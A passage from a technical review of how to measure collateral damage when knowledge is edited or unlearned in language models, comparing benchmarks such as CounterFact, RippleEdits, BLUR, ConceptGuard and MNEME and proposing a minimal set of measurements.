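MEMIT looks best on CounterFact, while fine-tuning looks best on CounterFact+. Stating a false fact before the question lowers even the unedited model's score by 20 points (first row), so ROME's raw score of 33% would exaggerate the damage from editing. The extra loss after editing is still large. But fine-tuning's advantage may partly reflect weaker edits, since Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues note that its edits carry over less well to rewordings.

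The divergence also rose much more for ROME and MEMIT than for fine-tuning, but the published values, around $10^{-5}$, are too small to be sums over the vocabulary. In GPT-2 XL, ROME shifted the average gap between the two answers' probabilities by 0.46 on CounterFact+, which requires a divergence of at least 0.1. The values may be averages over the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, in which case they could still be used to rank the editing methods but would understate the disturbance.

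Both versions of CounterFact leave out other facts about the edited subject, which RippleEdits covers. Some of its questions test whether the consequences of an edit follow, and others test whether unrelated facts about the same subject survive. It also checks relations with several correct answers. Adding a person's sibling, for example, should not erase siblings the model could already name. RippleEdits mainly found that editors often failed to carry an edit through to its consequences, but the questions about other facts on the same subject matter more for collateral damage. Such facts probably account for much of the heavy damage that Huang and colleagues found in GPT-J. Damage on that scale does not show up in ROME's four-point loss on CounterFact.

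RippleEdits can separate damage from intended change because a program can work out the consequences of each edit. Nobody has a comparable list of consequences for removing a field such as dangerous virology.

### Perplexity, logits and the form of the answer

Perplexity can be computed on any text, but it averages over every token, and a fact may depend on only one. If one token in a 100-token passage states a fact and its probability falls from 0.5 to 0.01, the loss on that token rises by 3.9, but the average loss rises by 0.039 and perplexity by only 4%. A slight change of style throughout the passage could raise perplexity as much without any loss of knowledge. In the PreUnlearn experiments, the gap between nearby and distant topics also appeared much larger when measured by perplexity than by accuracy.

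Miao and colleagues avoid this dilution by measuring only the probability of the words that answer the question. GPT-4o mini picks out these words, and it was correct in about 96 to 97% of 400 manually checked examples. They built the measure to test forgetting, but it would also work for neighbours.

Baser and colleagues used the logit shift in testing their forecasts, but a large shift shows only that the model has changed, not that its answers have become worse. Adding 0.1 to each of 50,000 logits produces a shift of length 22 but leaves every probability unchanged, while a far smaller shift flipped the answer in Jin and Ren's weight-loss example.

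Word overlap can rank a wrong answer above a right one. In an example from Miao and colleagues, the reference answer is a ten-word sentence naming J. K. Rowling as the author of the Harry Potter series. A model that repeats the sentence with the wrong name matches eight of the ten words in order, so its ROUGE-L recall is 0.8. A model that gives the right name but rearranges the sentence scores 0.2.

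Multiple-choice questions have clear right answers, but accuracy understates the loss because some guesses are correct. If a model can answer a share $K$ of the questions correctly without guessing and guesses among four options on the rest, its accuracy is $K + (1-K)/4$. By this formula, Zephyr's fall from 52.4% to 25.9% in virology means that $K$ fell from 36.5% to 1.2%, a loss of nearly all its virology knowledge. This correction is rough because a model can often rule out some of the options by reasoning.

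Multiple choice also cannot show whether a model can still write a coherent answer. After RMU, Zephyr kept almost all of its MMLU score, but nearly half of its answers to adjacent questions scored 1. A written answer takes many tokens instead of the single token needed to choose a letter, and the model can go wrong at each one. Open answers are therefore a better test of what a user would experience, provided the judge scores correctness and fluency separately, because the two kinds of failure need different repairs.

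### Tests that combine forget and retain material

Ordinary benchmarks assign each question to either the forget set or the retain set, but real questions can involve both. *BLUR* (Hu, Kale and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. The question is medical, but it concerns a toxin that is also studied in weapons research.

Most of BLUR's combined questions are simpler than this. They put a question from the forget set and an unrelated harmless one in the same prompt, such as a question about Harry Potter followed by one about a different fantasy series. BLUR then measures how much of the original model's answer to the harmless question remains. With Zephyr and WMDP, the score after gradient ascent was 0.23 when the harmless question stood alone and 0.06 when it followed a forget question. For SCRUB, an older unlearning method, it fell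 from 0.33 to 0.10.

This comparison lacks the original model's score on the combined questions. The original may also shorten or reword its answer when it is asked two questions at once. In one published example, it describes Euler's theorem differently depending on whether the question is asked alone, so its word-overlap score would drop too. CounterFact+ shows how large such an effect can be in an unedited model.

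Perplexity allows a fairer comparison because Hu and colleagues did report it for the original model. On the WMDP task, adding the forget question multiplied perplexity by 1.5 for the original model and by 2.0 to 5.3 for the five unlearned models. This suggests that the unlearned models handle mixed prompts worse. But on the benchmark's task of removing knowledge about famous people, perplexity fell for three of the five methods, so the pattern isn't consistent.

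BLUR's other, cleaner test replaces one wrong option in an MMLU question with a term from the forget set, so an algebra question might offer the name of a viral protein as an answer. The correct answer stays the same. RMU's score fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the scores for gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB changed by less than two points. The RMU model presumably still knew the material, since it did well on the original questions, but a single term from the removed field was enough to disrupt its answers.

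ConceptGuard tests harmless knowledge much closer to the target. Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, built 2,583 pairs of harmful and benign answers about 68 concepts, such as encryption and social engineering. They trained models on both halves and then tried to remove the harmful half. Judge models rate how helpful the answers to benign questions are and how harmful the answers to harmful ones are, both from 0 to 1. The separation score is helpfulness minus harmfulness. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were these:

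| Model | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| Trained on the benign half only | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| UNDIAL | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Here too, the size of the damage depends on the reference model. RMU lost 0.07 in helpfulness compared with the model it started from, but 0.15 compared with the model that never saw the harmful half. Both comparisons are reasonable, and ConceptGuard is unusual in allowing both.

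A model that refuses every question and one that answers every harmful and benign question equally well would both get a separation score of zero. Collateral damage shows up only in the helpfulness score, so researchers should report that separately.

Which concepts suffered most depended more on the model than on the method. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four methods on Llama. RippleBench's curves, however, depended mainly on the method. An average curve may therefore carry over between models even if the concepts at risk differ.

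ConceptGuard leaves out the most dangerous subjects, such as bioterrorism, so its results may not apply to them. The harmful answers come from GPT-3.5 and the benign ones from GPT-5, so a model could separate them partly by style. The test questions are drawn from the answers used in training, so the helpfulness score partly measures how well the model recalls those answers. The paper is also unclear about how many times each setting was run, because it mentions averages over three seeds in one place and a single run per setting in another.

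Matched benign questions can also be too easy. Ronchetti reports at least 99.6% accuracy on them after an edit that removes directions associated with hazardous text from a model's weights. But on Gemma, the same edit lowered the WMDP computer security score only from 41.1% to 39.1%, and a method that removes little will usually do little damage. A test on which models score almost 100% also can't detect a small loss of harder knowledge.

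### Comparing the two models' features

All these tests require someone to decide in advance what to ask. MNEME, from Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, looks for changed subjects without such a list. It runs the same general text through the original and the altered model and trains a crosscoder on their activations. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes two models with one set of features:

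$$z = \text{TopK}\left(E[h_0; h]\right), \qquad \hat{h}_0 = z D_0, \qquad \hat{h} = z D.$$

Here $h_0$ and $h$ are the original and altered models' activations for the same input, $E$ is the shared encoder, and TopK keeps only the strongest features. Each feature has one vector in $D_0$ for the original model and another in $D$ for the altered one. If the second vector is much shorter, unlearning has probably weakened that feature. A language model then describes what the texts that most activate the feature have in common and assigns a subject label.

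Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens of text and roughly 100,000 features per model. After they used RMU to unlearn WMDP knowledge, MNEME's labels matched the affected MMLU subjects with 92 to 98% accuracy on three models, compared with 47% for random guessing.

That result does not show that MNEME can find damage that MMLU misses, because the affected MMLU subjects were used as the ground truth. It also depends on how large a drop counts as an effect. The published figures for a separate test, on a model fine-tuned to write insecure code, are inconsistent. Random guessing has a precision of 100%, which would normally mean that every subject counted as affected. Accuracy would then equal recall, as it does for the two simple baselines, but MNEME's accuracy is 92.2% and its recall is 63.0%.

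MNEME needs the altered model, so it detects side effects after they have happened, although its title refers to predicting them. It could still suggest subjects that a developer had not thought to test. But general text contains little specialist virology, so the crosscoder may learn few features for the subjects most at risk. A weakened feature may also be part of the intended removal, so the developer would still need to test the model with questions to find out what it can no longer do.

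### Lost or only suppressed

The early networks' quick relearning suggested that a model may still hold knowledge it can no longer use. Whether knowledge is inaccessible or erased makes no practical difference to a user, but it matters for repair.

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much accuracy unlearned models recover after a short round of further training. In one experiment, a model with 6 billion weights went through 100 removal requests with gradient ascent. Its accuracy on the retain set fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, then returned to 65.0% after the further training. At a learning rate six times as high, accuracy fell to zero and recovered only to 1.8%. Accuracy was very low in both cases right after unlearning, so that measurement alone would not have shown how differently the two models would recover.

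The researchers used four measures to look for a difference inside the models. Two are based on the directions in which activations vary most, and compare how far these directions turned and how far the activations moved. Fisher information estimates how strongly the model's output depends on each weight. The fourth, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how a set of texts is arranged in the two models. In its usual linear form, with one row of centred activations per text in the matrices $X$ and $Y$, it is

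$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F\, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}.$$

Xu and colleagues report that the representations stayed largely intact when the loss was reversible and changed much more when it was not.

These measures can help explain a loss but cannot replace testing the model's answers. CKA stays at 1 if every activation in a layer changes sign, even though later layers would then receive inputs they were never trained to use. It also gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. If a developer computes it on general text, losing a small subject may hardly affect it, so the text should come from the neighbouring subjects at risk.

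Repairing the damage can also bring back harmful answers. When Ko and colleagues trained an LLMU model further on the harmless questions it had failed, its average score on adjacent questions rose from 3.5 to more than 7, but its rate of harmful answers rose from zero to 10% or 90%, depending on the training objective. A repaired model therefore needs a new removal test before the repair can count as a success.

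### Whether metrics rank methods alike

The best-scoring editor differs between CounterFact and CounterFact+, and the ranking of unlearning methods also depends on the metric. In Ko and colleagues' tests on Mistral, gradient ascent did the most damage on adjacent questions, while LLMU did the most on MT-Bench. In BLUR, RMU scored higher than gradient ascent, NPO and SCRUB on ordinary MMLU questions but lower than all three when a wrong option contained a term from the forget set.

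Combining several goals into one score can hide damage too. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU using the harmonic mean of their scores for forgetting, privacy and utility. SimNPO came first with 0.53 and RMU second with 0.52. On utility alone, which combines performance on kept knowledge with fluency on the forget set, SimNPO scored 1.00 and RMU came last with 0.61. The researchers warn that combining the scores differently can change the ranking considerably.

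The researchers also tested 12 metrics by training 30 models on the facts to be forgotten and 30 on similar data without them, then checking how well each metric separated the two groups. Each result is the probability that the metric scores a random model from the first group higher than one from the second, so 0.5 is chance. Truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of right and wrong answers, reached 0.95. Extraction strength, which measures how much of a text a model can complete from its beginning, reached 0.92, and ROUGE only 0.79. Extraction strength ranked first overall because its scores also held up better when the researchers compressed the models or trained them further.

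*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) extends this test to 20 metrics, including some that examine the model's internals, and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) adapts it to models that handle both text and images. All three papers test measures of forgetting. A metric that detects forgetting well may still be poor at detecting damage to neighbouring facts, where the loss is usually partial and uneven. Dorna and colleagues' design would work for locality metrics if the models lacked known shares of the neighbouring facts, such as 1%, 5% and 20%.

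Without such a test, the four requirements are the best available way to compare the metrics:

| Metric | Covers knowledge at risk | Detects small or concentrated loss | Separates harm from harmless change | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU average | Very thinly | No | Mostly | Original |
| Adjacent questions | Yes, but filtering removes many close neighbours | Yes, with enough questions | Mostly, if the judge is sound | Original |
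| Search for failures | Broadly | Yes, but gives no damage rate | Partly, and favours gibberish | Original |
| CounterFact | Other subjects with the same answer | Often misses it | Partly, since it compares only two answers | Unedited, if reported |
| CounterFact+ with divergence | The same facts after a mention of the edit | Yes | The divergence does not | Unedited |
| RippleEdits | Other facts about the edited subject | Yes, for single edits | Yes | Unedited |
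| Perplexity and logit shift | Depends on the text | Perplexity dilutes it | No | Original |
| BLUR, combined questions | Mostly unrelated knowledge | Yes, in mixed prompts | Poorly, because it uses word overlap | Original, but without its overlap score on mixed prompts |
| ConceptGuard | Benign uses of the same concept | Yes, by concept | Partly, if helpfulness is separate | Trained on benign data only |
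| MNEME | Depends on the text | Unknown for rare subjects | No | Original |
| CKA and similar measures | Depends on the text | Poorly on general text | No | Original |

### A minimal set of measurements

No metric in the table meets all four requirements, but a developer can cover most of them with five measurements:

1. Ask a random sample of harmless questions about neighbours, chosen before unlearning and kept out of the retain set. Report each band of distance separately, and include questions that resemble the forget set only in form. Compare the two models question by question. If 10% of answers go from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, the net loss is 5 points, with a standard error of about 3 points for 166 questions and 1.2 points for 1,000.
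2. Ask some of these questions in both multiple-choice and open form. Shuffle the options, and have the judge score correctness and fluency separately, with people checking a sample of its decisions.
3. Repeat some questions with a harmless mention of the removed field in the prompt or in a wrong option. Give the original model the same prompts, since the mention alone may lower its score.
4. Measure removal on the same saved version of the model, and compare methods only at similar levels of removal. Repeat the unlearning with several random seeds, because LLMU's damage varied widely from run to run.
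5. Run a broad benchmark to detect general collapse and an automated search to find the worst failures. Report the search results as examples, without turning them into a damage rate.
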